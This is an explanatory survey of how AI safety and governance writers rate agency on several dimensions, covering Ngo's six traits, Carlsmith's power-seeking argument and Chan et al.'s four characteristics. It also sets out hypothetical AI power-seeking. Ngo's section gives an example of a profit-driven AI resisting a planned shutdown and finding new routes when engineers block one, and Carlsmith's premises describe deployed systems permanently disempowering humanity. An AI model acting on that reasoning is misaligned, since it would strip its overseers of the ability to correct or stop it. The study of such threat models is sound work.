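# Multidimensional accounts of AI agency in safety and governance writing

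## What it means to give agency several dimensions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of some goal, and agency is whatever makes a system an agent. Researchers have argued about what that is since at least the early 1990s. Many people who write on AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) and AI governance (the rules and institutions meant to control them) now treat agency as a matter of degree in several respects, such as how well a system plans or how long it works without human direction. They rate each respect separately instead of asking whether the system is an agent.

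Two Microsoft products show the problem with asking only whether a system is an agent. Copilot Chat is a chatbot that answers questions, searches the web if needed, and keeps nothing once the session ends. Copilot Agents extend the assistant with tools. A customer sets up a repeatable task, connects the software to other programs and data, and leaves it running until somebody switches it off. Microsoft calls the version with tools an agent, and most people would probably agree, but a reader can't tell from the label what the tools changed and what they left the same.

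In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) rated both products and two from OpenAI on eight features. The OpenAI products were Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes reports on them, and Operator, which uses a web browser and fills in forms. On the rating scale, 0 means non-agentic, 1 basic, 2 sophisticated, and 3 a speculative human-like level that none of the four products reached. The ratings describe the products as of February 2025, and some rest on the researchers' own estimates because the companies had published too little information.

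| Feature | Copilot Chat | Copilot Agents | Deep Research | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge scope | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Normative alignment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Perception | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interactivity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Operation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contextualization | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Copilot Chat and Copilot Agents have different ratings in four rows and the same ratings in four. Copilot Agents, which has tools, can act on other software, runs continuously and retains details from earlier sessions. Its reasoning rating is still zero, which on this scale means that it responds without planning. A buyer or a regulator would want to know that it can do more but plans no better. Deep Research is nearly the reverse, since it revises its plans as it works but cannot act on anything outside its own report.

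The remaining row that changes is normative alignment, the extent to which a system takes account of ethical and social rules. Wissuchek and Zschech added it to the list after using Deep Research itself to test a draft on 43 systems and suggest changes. Following rules probably doesn't make anything more of an agent, since a burglar is as much an agent as a police officer.

### The terms

Philosophers have traditionally defined a concept by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets them all falls under the concept. For example, a figure is a triangle if and only if it is flat, closed and has three straight sides. Under such a definition, everything either falls under the concept or doesn't. People apply a cluster concept, by contrast,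 to things that have enough features from a list, none of which is necessary by itself.

A dimension is one respect in which a system can have more or less agency, rated separately from the others. Each row of the table is a dimension in this sense. The word can mislead because it is also used for choices between kinds of agency, which are not matters of degree. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses it this way to distinguish moral from legal, individual from collective, and human from non-human agency.

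A column of the table is a profile, which lists a system's ratings on all dimensions without a total. A score combines the ratings on several dimensions into a single number or rank, which can make different systems look similar. Added up over all eight rows, Copilot Agents' ratings come to 11 and Deep Research's to 10, although Copilot Agents cannot plan and Deep Research cannot act (Wissuchek and Zschech do not report these sums). Agenticness is the degree to which a system is an agent, and a score is one attempt to quantify it.

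The scale from 0 to 3 is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but the steps between them need not be equal in size. On the interactivity row, 0 stands for a system that takes no action, 1 for one that uses tools its makers supplied, and 2 for one that builds new tools. Nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

Last, a threshold is a level on a dimension or score below which a system does not count as an agent, or a rule does not apply. Wissuchek and Zschech use a milder sort, which divides high agency from low. They treat the top four rows as cognitive agency and the bottom four as environmental agency, add up each half, and call six points or more high. Copilot Agents score 5 and 6, Deep Research 7 and 3. Operator clears the line on both halves and Copilot Chat on neither. (The sums take every step to be worth the same, which an ordinal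 scale does not guarantee.)

### The lists of 1995 to 2004

Lists of features are much older than the current argument, but their makers wanted them for other purposes.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, were surveying a young engineering field for people who wanted to build such systems. They repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in just the way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. Disagreement over the word did not trouble them much so long as people were building useful things, though they warned that without discussion it might become a "noise" term. They then described two usages. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

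- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

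The stronger notion adds concepts people normally apply to one another, such as belief, intention and obligation. Neither notion allows for degrees, so a system either has the four properties or lacks them.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, had a narrower aim. Colleagues kept telling them that agents sounded just like computer programs, so they wanted a definition that would separate the two. They reviewed about a dozen existing definitions and found several so loose that a payroll program might pass. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to affect by its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker run after the writing is finished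 typically fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects during typing might pass. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accepted, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

They also drew up a table of nine properties. Every agent must have four of them (it is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuous in time), and the others, including learning, mobility and communication, define subclasses. "Each feature defines a dimension", they wrote, but each dimension has only two positions, present and absent. The dimensions sort agents into cells of a grid, with mobile learning agents in one cell and mobile agents that do not learn in another. The table is therefore less like the later multidimensional accounts than it first appears.

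The third list comes from ethics. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) wanted to show that a system can be a moral agent, a source of good or evil actions, without free will, feelings or any mental states. They therefore needed criteria that don't mention minds, and chose interactivity (the system changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can change state without one) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features someone has chosen to describe it by, so the same machine may be an agent under one description and not under another. Their definition of autonomy is less demanding than the usual one in governance writing, which is the extent to which a system acts without human direction or supervision. The list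 also omits goals, as Wissuchek and Zschech point out; they added a goal condition from another source before building their own typology.

The 1995 list has lasted best. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, still defines an AI agent by the list's four properties. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and operating in open environments. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, complain that only the weak notion of agency survived, and that researchers then reduced it to autonomy and goal-directedness.

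### Why safety and governance writers took up lists

These lists are poor tools for sorting systems by risk, which none of their authors was trying to do. Franklin and Graesser's definition counts both a thermostat and a program that runs a chemical plant as agents. A law that used "agents" in that sense would cover both and give an inspector no basis for deciding which to visit first.

One obvious fix is to rank systems on a single scale, as the car industry does with the SAE levels, which rate a vehicle from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving it does. Wilson and colleagues object that such a scale treats autonomy as one thing when it is several. There is no obvious level for a robot that works by itself on an orderly factory floor but fails in a crowded public space, or for one that finds its own way around but depends on people to tell it where to go.

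The other pressure came from the market, as the word "agent" spread to things with little in common once companies began building products on large language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites two papers from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to reach medical decisions, and in the other, they are systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Companies also define the term differently. Anthropic defines agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. A program in which the model picks one of two fixed branches meets LangChain's definition but probably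 not Anthropic's.

Bent worries that policy will inherit the confusion over agency, and there is some sign of this. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) classifies ChatGPT on its own as non-agentic and a system that carries out a whole literature review as agentic. Yet OpenAI offers ChatGPT subscribers Deep Research, which does much of that work, so the product's name does not determine whether a given use is agentic. Ratings at least apply to what a system does. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes furthest in this direction and proposes three dimensions specifically for regulators: how rigidly a system holds its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. The aim is to measure agency separately from intelligence, so that a rule could limit agency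 without limiting intelligence.

### Minimum requirements plus a spectrum

Bent would keep the yes-or-no question, asking it first with a short list of requirements and grading only the systems that pass. Bent uses "agenticness" instead of "agency" because philosophers and sociologists use "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully.

In Bent's view, a system must do three things to count as an agent at all. It must change its environment in a lasting way that an observer could detect. It must pursue goals through planning in several steps, adjusting them to circumstances. And it must keep and update a representation of its environment's state that carries over from one interaction to the next. Bent therefore excludes simple chatbots, as well as basic classifiers, which only turn an input into a label.

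Systems that pass are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, using memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. On autonomy, a trading program that halts when it meets a known type of error is threshold, an inspection drone that reroutes around unexpected obstacles is intermediate, and a factory control system that works out its own response to a new combination of breakdowns is advanced. Bent rates a robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate on temporal coherence and autonomy and threshold on interaction and goals, and rates a hypothetical system that runs its own scientific research as advanced on all five dimensions. Bent says that these ratings are one author's illustrations and are not based on measurements.

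Bent calls a language model with access to tools an edge case, which may or may not qualify as an agent depending on how its makers built it. Wissuchek and Zschech's ratings allow a rough test of Copilot Agents, which act on other software and keep a memory, so they seem to meet two of Bent's requirements. But if their reasoning really is one-shot, they do not plan in several steps and so do not qualify as agents.

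Bent's minimum threshold has problems. Its three requirements don't include autonomy, although Bent cites a 1999 textbook for the claim that researchers agreed only on autonomy's central place. They don't include learning either, but the paper is inconsistent about this. Static expert systems, which apply a fixed store of rules, fall below the minimum partly because they cannot learn, yet the vacuum cleaner passes even though, on Bent's own description, it cannot improve with experience. This may only be a slip, but it matters because a system that falls below the minimum gets no ratings at all.

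The two-stage pattern now appears in practical risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use. It draws on a model by Bommarito and colleagues in which a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives and acts, as a thermostat seems to. To be "agentic", a system needs further properties, including repeated cycles of perceiving and acting.

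Other answers to the yes-or-no question fall into four positions. Richard Ngo treats agency as a set of cognitive traits. Chan et al. (2023) and Shavit et al. (2023) treat it as a property that comes in degrees and matters for governance because harms may grow as agency increases.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and separately Leonard Dung, prefer to describe a system's agency as a profile across several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has four: autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters), goal complexity (how hard, many-layered or wide-ranging its goals can be) and generality (the breadth of tasks and domains it can work in). *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) shows one use for such a list. In its experiments on whom people consider the cause of a harm, the experimenters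 raised autonomy and left the other three dimensions unchanged. Dung's "agency profile" also includes efficacy, but adds planning and intentionality. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) applies Dung's profile to medical ethics.

The remaining position is that a list of features is no substitute for a definition, and that there should be a single one.

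## Agency as a set of cognitive traits: Ngo's six dimensions

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) addresses the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain too much power over people. Ngo uses AGI to mean AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks. Such a system might seek power as a means to some other goal, want it for its own sake, or have it because people handed it over. Ngo focuses mostly on the first case, and he wrote his list of agency traits to identify the systems that would seek power for that reason.

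The usual argument that an AI would do this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving oneself, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more money and more computers. Ngo accepts the thesis but argues that it predicts dangerous behaviour only in some systems. Such a system must have final goals large enough for extra power to help, and it must identify the intermediate goals and pursue them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He calls this combination goal-directed agency.

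A superintelligent system might lack goal-directed agency. It might follow rules whatever the outcome, care only about small things close at hand, or carry out instructions without wanting anything, as a calculator does. Human behaviour doesn't settle the question. People save money and seek influence, but evolution gave them a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from reasoning about what power is good for. The human conquest of the planet also didn't require anyone to plan it over centuries, since many people each made a slightly better tool or explored a little further.

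Ngo distinguishes a system's own goals from its design objective, which is whatever its makers or evolution selected it to do well. Knowing what people built a system to do therefore doesn't help much in identifying its goals. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies by instinct, without understanding what the instincts are for. Ngo thought the same was probably true of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft.

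### Three definitions Ngo rejected

Economists and decision theorists often describe an agent as something that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. But almost any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose a robot only twitches. If U equals 1 when the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 otherwise, then the robot perfectly maximises U. Saying that an AI will maximise some utility function therefore rules nothing out, which is why Ngo gave up on this definition. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same point to argue that intelligence alone does not imply goal-directedness. It leaves open the separate argument that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems.

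Ngo later became a little more sympathetic to talk of utility. In the 2022 podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he and Filan discussed his debate on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. Ngo and others had tried hard to find a precise technical argument about utility functions in Yudkowsky's work and had failed. He now thought Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point towards a better theory of agency that nobody has yet.

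The second definition is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and seeing whether this predicts what it does. Ngo agrees with Dennett that calling something an agent is a modelling choice that works only at some levels of description. But the method needs some prior idea of which goals the thing is likely to have. People have this for one another and for familiar machines, but they may not have it for a neural network with a trillion parameters. A commenter on the report replied that goals have a special structure (they are compressed, for example), so there are fewer candidates than Ngo implied. That probably helps, but only if goals that are short to describe in the AI's concepts are also short to describe in ours.

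Both definitions are based only on behaviour, so neither accounts for a system that is trying to do something and doing it badly. A weak chess player wants to win, but a spectator who saw only the moves might conclude otherwise. Ngo therefore wanted a definition that refers to the cognition behind the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had proposed one, in which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. Ngo called this a promising start but objected that it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objected that the definition does not distinguish a person making plans from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments. Ngo went on to describe the cognition in more detail, while other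 researchers have since returned to behaviour with causal and statistical definitions.

### The six traits

Being intelligent involves a range of abilities, and in Ngo's view being goal-directed involves some further ones:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A physics model or language model trained on third-person data might have a very sophisticated picture of the world that leaves out the model itself and its outputs.
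- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one". Some researchers try to produce such limits on purpose, through what they call myopic training.
- Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes. (In moral philosophy the word names a theory of right action; Ngo uses it for any preference that depends mainly on consequences.) Humans fall well short of this, since they often keep to a rule even when breaking it would get them what they want.
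- Scale: its choice is sensitive to effects over large distances and long times. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore the long-term effects of what it does.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the single plan it judges best. A person in two minds lacks coherence, as does a person whose goals keep changing. So does a group whose members want different things.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. A system without flexibility goes on repeating a pattern of behaviour that has stopped working. Ngo also imagines a group of AIs in which one member can carry out the group's plan but cannot rethink it.

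The best case for this list is that each trait supplies a step in the argument that having goals leads an AI to seek power. Suppose an AI has the goal of raising a company's profits, and the company plans to switch it off next month. To resist the shutdown for the sake of profit, the AI must understand that it is one of the things affecting profits (self-awareness). It must consider plans that include staying on (planning) and prefer them for their consequences, without a rule forbidding them (consequentialism). It must care about profits after next month (scale). Its parts must not work against the plan (coherence), and if the engineers block one route, it must find another (flexibility). If any trait is missing, the danger shrinks or takes a different form. Ngo doesn't set the argument out this way, but it explains why his list includes scale but not mobility or communication, which were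 on Franklin and Graesser's 1996 list. It also explains why he leaves out autonomy, since a system could have all six traits while its makers supervised every action.

### Cases and qualifications

Ngo applies the list to several systems. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers based on congestion, and it may have some of the other traits to a slight degree. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. An AGI as traditionally pictured has all six traits, so it could seek influence as a means to its goals.

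A question-answering system could be very capable without being much of an agent. It might lack planning and simply return an answer. Or it might plan how to work out the answer but lack consequentialism, so that it would not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Only a lack of consequentialism seems to offer much protection against manipulation, since a single well-chosen sentence can manipulate someone without a long plan.

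The traits can also belong to a group. Ngo sees no reason why all six should be in one neural network, and he thinks a group of specialised AIs could be much more agentic than any of its members. That might make it easier to deploy some members safely by themselves. But training that sets members against one another would probably make the group less coherent and encourage each member to seek influence for itself.

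Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum. A system can be high on some and very low on others, so there are many ways to be less than fully agentic. Filan called the traits "sliders". Ngo claims only that the six are a good starting point, not that they are precise or complete. He gives no levels or tests for them, so readers cannot tell from his report whether, for example, a dog is more consequentialist than a GPS navigator.

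The most important qualification is that whether an AI seeks power also depends on its goals. A highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence, while an AI that wants power for its own sake might seek it without having many of the six traits. A system that rates highly on all six could therefore seek power as a means to other goals, but it won't necessarily do so.

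### What would produce the traits

Ngo thinks that very intelligent AIs will acquire the traits more easily, but not automatically. He argues that the traits have to develop during training, and that they won't unless the training selects for them. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing without being particularly goal-directed. He also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills humans find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and the reverse. If that pattern holds, scientific research might be easier to build into an AI than goals and desires. Understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to humans because evolution selected their ancestors for acting on what they knew, but the two might be separable in an AI trained mainly to answer questions.

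Even strong selection does not necessarily produce a desire for power. Ngo told Filan that dog breeders have, in some abstract sense, rewarded dogs for wanting to take over the world, since a dog that ruled could secure everything the breeders select for. But breeding shaped dogs' motives in other directions, and nobody worries about dogs seeking power. He hoped the same might be true of AIs somewhat more intelligent than people.

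But Ngo also describes pressures in the other direction. In an open-ended training environment, such as a detailed simulated world, agents that strategise over long periods will generally do better, so training will favour them. Competition adds to this, because an agent with rivals has to change its plans quickly and benefits from looking further ahead than they do. (He notes that interaction among many agents is hard to predict, and that in humans it also led to altruism.) Companies will also want training methods that produce AIs able to work out their own way of doing a task, because this ability is more useful the broader the task is. Finally, an AI able to modify itself would have a reason to become more agentic, since that would help it reach its goals.

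Scale needs a separate explanation because training tasks are smaller and shorter than many of the tasks people want done, so training cannot select directly for very large goals. Ngo expects these goals to arise by generalisation. Evolution never selected humans for caring about what happens in several centuries, yet some people do care and plan accordingly. Similarly, an AI that always received rewards for gathering resources in a small simulation might come to want as many resources as possible anywhere. Researchers would also have reasons to encourage this kind of generalisation, because an AI can't run a company without weighing consequences years ahead.

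These pressures all increase the traits together, which makes it less reassuring that intelligence and agency can be separated. Developers might be able to separate them if they wanted to, but they mostly have reasons to want both.

Ngo's 2020 comments on language models are now mainly of historical interest. He could imagine them becoming able to answer questions no human could answer while still lacking all six traits. But AI companies began to reward language models for completing tasks with several steps, and they now sell the results as agents, such as Deep Research, which revises its plans as it works. In 2022 Ngo told Filan that he expected AIs to become competent at tasks lasting minutes, then hours, then days, before they could manage work that takes months. Progress has roughly followed that order so far. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they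 take skilled humans and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025, although METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as METR's tasks can measure.

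Long tasks probably require some planning and flexibility, so the record fits Ngo's claim that the traits result from selection, though better text prediction alone might also have produced them. The record provides little evidence about scale, because a model can work on a program for sixteen hours without having any goals for what happens in the world afterwards.

### Objections and replies

One of several objections in the comments on Ngo's report was that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together amount to a description of an optimiser. The commenter argued that a system that picks plans by their outcomes needs some objective to judge them by, so Ngo had run into the same difficulty as Hubinger and colleagues. Ngo replied that his definition relies on the system representing the values of its choices, not on an explicit objective function, but admitted that he didn't know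 how much of an improvement this was. The commenter answered that people can at least notice and fix an obvious oddity in a definition, whereas in Ngo's version the oddity was hidden. The objection seems mostly right. Ngo's list does distinguish a human planner from gradient descent, which has no model of itself and makes no long plans, but it does little to resolve the puzzle about representation.

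Ngo agreed with the same commenter that a goal-directed agent need not have one goal forever. He said that a system needs to keep a goal for more than a few minutes, and that it counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the criteria, even if it isn't perfect on all of them. That makes the list sound like a cluster concept, and the forum post *agency is not a natural kind* disputes that the word "agency" names a single kind of thing. The commenter also said that a system restricted to a few types of plan could still be goal-directed, and Ngo accepted that the restriction only makes it less so. Doing only what they have seen others do also makes people less goal-directed.

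Another commenter argued that an AI does not need large-scale goals to be dangerous. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the modest goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into a computer to do it. Ngo answered that the example leaves out how an AI comes to have a goal. If training rewarded it for solving problems and never gave it a chance to seize resources, its goal might be to solve problems by thinking about them. He compared this with wanting to put a cup on a table. If doing so somehow required world peace, he would shrug and leave the cup where it was. He conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad term, because he meant how an agent thinks about its goal as well as how big the goal is.

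A commenter also suggested that thinking about the problem and seizing the solar system differ in degree of agency, with the same goal in both cases. That is a fair reading of Ngo's own definition of scale. It also shows that he cannot fully separate the traits from the content of the goals, since how far a goal extends depends partly on what the goal is. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* describes a future with AIs of the type he had in mind. Some of them try to make Walmart profitable, using strategic plans and business forecasts. They do not build nanotechnology to control people's brains, because that isn't the pattern of behaviour their designers gave them. The scenario is hypothetical, but it seems coherent.

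Another complaint was that the list leaves out emotion, pain and pleasure, which accompany agency in every organism known to have it. Those feelings might well restrain a powerful agent, through compassion or a sense of depending on others. But they would matter to Ngo's question mainly by influencing what the agent wants, which he treats separately.

Yudkowsky poses the most serious challenge, because he doubts that the traits can vary independently. As Ngo explained this view to Filan, general intelligence consists largely of working out intermediate steps towards a goal and seeing the larger pattern behind a particular case. A safe system would have to reason about everything except people as a means, and generalise about everything except its own goals. These exceptions become less natural as the system becomes more capable. Ngo agreed about systems far beyond human ability, but thought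 that systems somewhat better than humans might do a great deal of useful work before the traits became inseparable. Evolution made humans much better at expanding, gathering resources and fighting than at mathematics, so AIs might overtake people in research well before they overtake them in seeking power.

Filan objected that an AI that did good safety research would need to reason well about means and ends, and to know a lot about people in order to tell what counts as safe. That might already be enough for it to treat people as means. Ngo accepted this as a reason not to hand the whole problem to an AI and wait for the answer, and said that many current proposals try to reduce the danger through supervision. By then he had lost some confidence in myopic training. He argued that a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods, and he had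 seen no explanation of how it could avoid caring about the long term. He thereby conceded a good part of Yudkowsky's point, at least for planning and scale.

### Carlsmith's three properties

A shorter list for the same purpose appeared the following year. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls Ngo's analysis probably the most similar to his own. His list has three properties:

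- advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion;
- agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world;
- strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

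These properties appear in the first of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument. The premises are that by 2070, (1) people will be able to build systems with all three properties at an affordable cost, and (2) they will have strong reasons to build and use them. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would sometimes do so but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put the first premise at about 65% and the overall probability at about 5%,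 then raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Unlike Ngo's six dimensions, Carlsmith's three properties are all required. A system that lacks one falls outside his argument, however much it has of the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, has agentic planning because it plans using a model, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model might understand power well and still not qualify, if it never used that understanding to make plans. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense either, unless it wrote the plan to promote an objective of its own. These boundaries are still imprecise. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and he deliberately set the bar for capability low enough to include some systems too weak to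 be very threatening.

Carlsmith's agentic planning covers roughly what Ngo splits into planning and consequentialism, and strategic awareness covers self-awareness along with some of scale. Coherence is mostly absent, since the system's objectives may change with circumstances and need not be long-term. Advanced capability has no counterpart among the six because Ngo discusses intelligence separately. Carlsmith also avoids the puzzle about representation by not requiring an explicit objective function or any particular algorithm. The system only has to do something close enough to planning with a model that people can predict its behaviour on that basis. This is partly a return to Dennett's approach, and it has the same problem of knowing which objectives to assume. Thermostats and forest fires still don't qualify, while Carlsmith considered AlphaStar and GPT-3, the leading language model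 of 2020, unclear cases.

Carlsmith also expects pressure towards agentic systems, mainly because planning is so useful, but he is wary of inferring too much from this, since people have often been wrong to claim that an AI must have some ability because humans use it for the same task. Not every part of a system needs to be an agent, either. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with separate programs. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that the predictor rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for other systems. None of the programs is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they produce plans to do so. Rating each program separately on Ngo's six traits would reveal little agency, so the ratings would have to cover the whole arrangement.

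## Agency as a matter of degree for governance: Chan et al. and Shavit et al.

Ngo and Carlsmith wanted to identify systems that might take power from people. A program that recommends videos is far from able to do that, but it may still cause harm that nobody intended. Two papers from 2023 connected these more ordinary harms to a system's degree of agency, and several later lists build on one or both papers.

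In June 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues published the first of the two papers, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, for researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing. That field had documented how software used in areas such as policing, finance and health care harms people. Chan and colleagues wanted the field to anticipate harms as well, and they expected new ones from machine learning systems that need less and less direction.

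Chan et al. chose the word "agency" to counter the view that the designers of an algorithm fully control what it does. One review they quote defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". They accept this definition for many purposes, but it leaves out how a learning system acquires its behaviour. Engineers supply an objective and a training procedure, and the system develops its behaviour during training. Chan et al. also distinguish agency from bugs, since a system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still do something nobody foresaw.

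### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics instead, each a matter of degree:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers give it when they have not told it concretely how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating them or stepping in.
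- Goal-directedness: how far it "acts as if it is designed/trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective".
- Long-term planning: how far people have designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, to make predictions a long way ahead, or both.

They illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks out the relevant results, reads them, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and WebGPT, a language model from OpenAI that searches the web, could already do some of these steps. The goal is the same in both cases, but the user of the more agentic system makes far fewer decisions along the way. For example, the user doesn't specify which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

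Three of the characteristics match principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a shareholder, hands tasks to an agent, such as a manager, with different incentives and information. The agent acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), often toward distant goals (long-term planning), and chooses the means (underspecification). Chan and colleagues treat people as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents. They also find underspecification, along with goal-directedness, in a standard AI textbook, where a rational agent picks the action it expects to do best on a performance measure.

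The third definition, goal-directedness, concerns how a system behaves, whatever its history, while the fourth, long-term planning, concerns what people designed or trained it to do. Chan and colleagues also describe "emergent agency", which nobody built in on purpose. For example, developers train language models to predict text, but adding "let's think step-by-step" to a request turned out to make the models much better at reasoning in sequence, which is useful for long tasks. A strict reading of the fourth definition excludes such unintended abilities, but Chan and colleagues probably meant "trained to" to cover whatever training produces.

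### What "tend to increase" means

In the abstract, Chan and colleagues write that the four characteristics, "particularly in combination, tend to increase the agency" of a system. In the body of the paper, they write that the more of the characteristics a system has, the more agency "we can consider it to have". This suggests that the characteristics are reasons for calling a system more of an agent, and that "tend to" allows for cases in which one of them counts for little by itself. The abstract could also mean that the characteristics cause agency, but then agency would have to be something separate from them, and Chan and colleagues never say what it is.

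A thermostat, for example, acts on a room without human help and behaves as if it had a quantifiable objective, so it rates high on two characteristics. But its designers fixed exactly how it responds, and it does no planning. A chatbot that writes a ten-year business strategy does a lot of planning, but a person has to carry the strategy out. If the same chatbot could also send emails and spend the company's money, its planning would matter much more. Chan and colleagues seem to mean this effect when they write "particularly in combination", though they give no weights or formula.

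One of Chan et al.'s own examples fits their list poorly. They say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three characteristics, and that they prefer to keep these concepts separate. They argue that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they operate only inside the factory and affect only the product they are supposed to make. This treats agency as all-or-nothing, although they had just described it as a matter of degree. It also relies on criteria outside the list, since none of the four characteristics concerns the size of a system's surroundings or whether its effects are intended. Underspecification would better explain why these robots have little agency, since engineers program a typical factory robot's movements in advance. A robot that worked out for itself how to assemble the product would be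 more agentic even if it never left the building.

### From recommendations to slow harms

Many of the harms that worry Chan and colleagues are delayed or systemic (spread throughout a society). Neither kind requires high-stakes decisions. Setting the rent on one flat is a small matter, but Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

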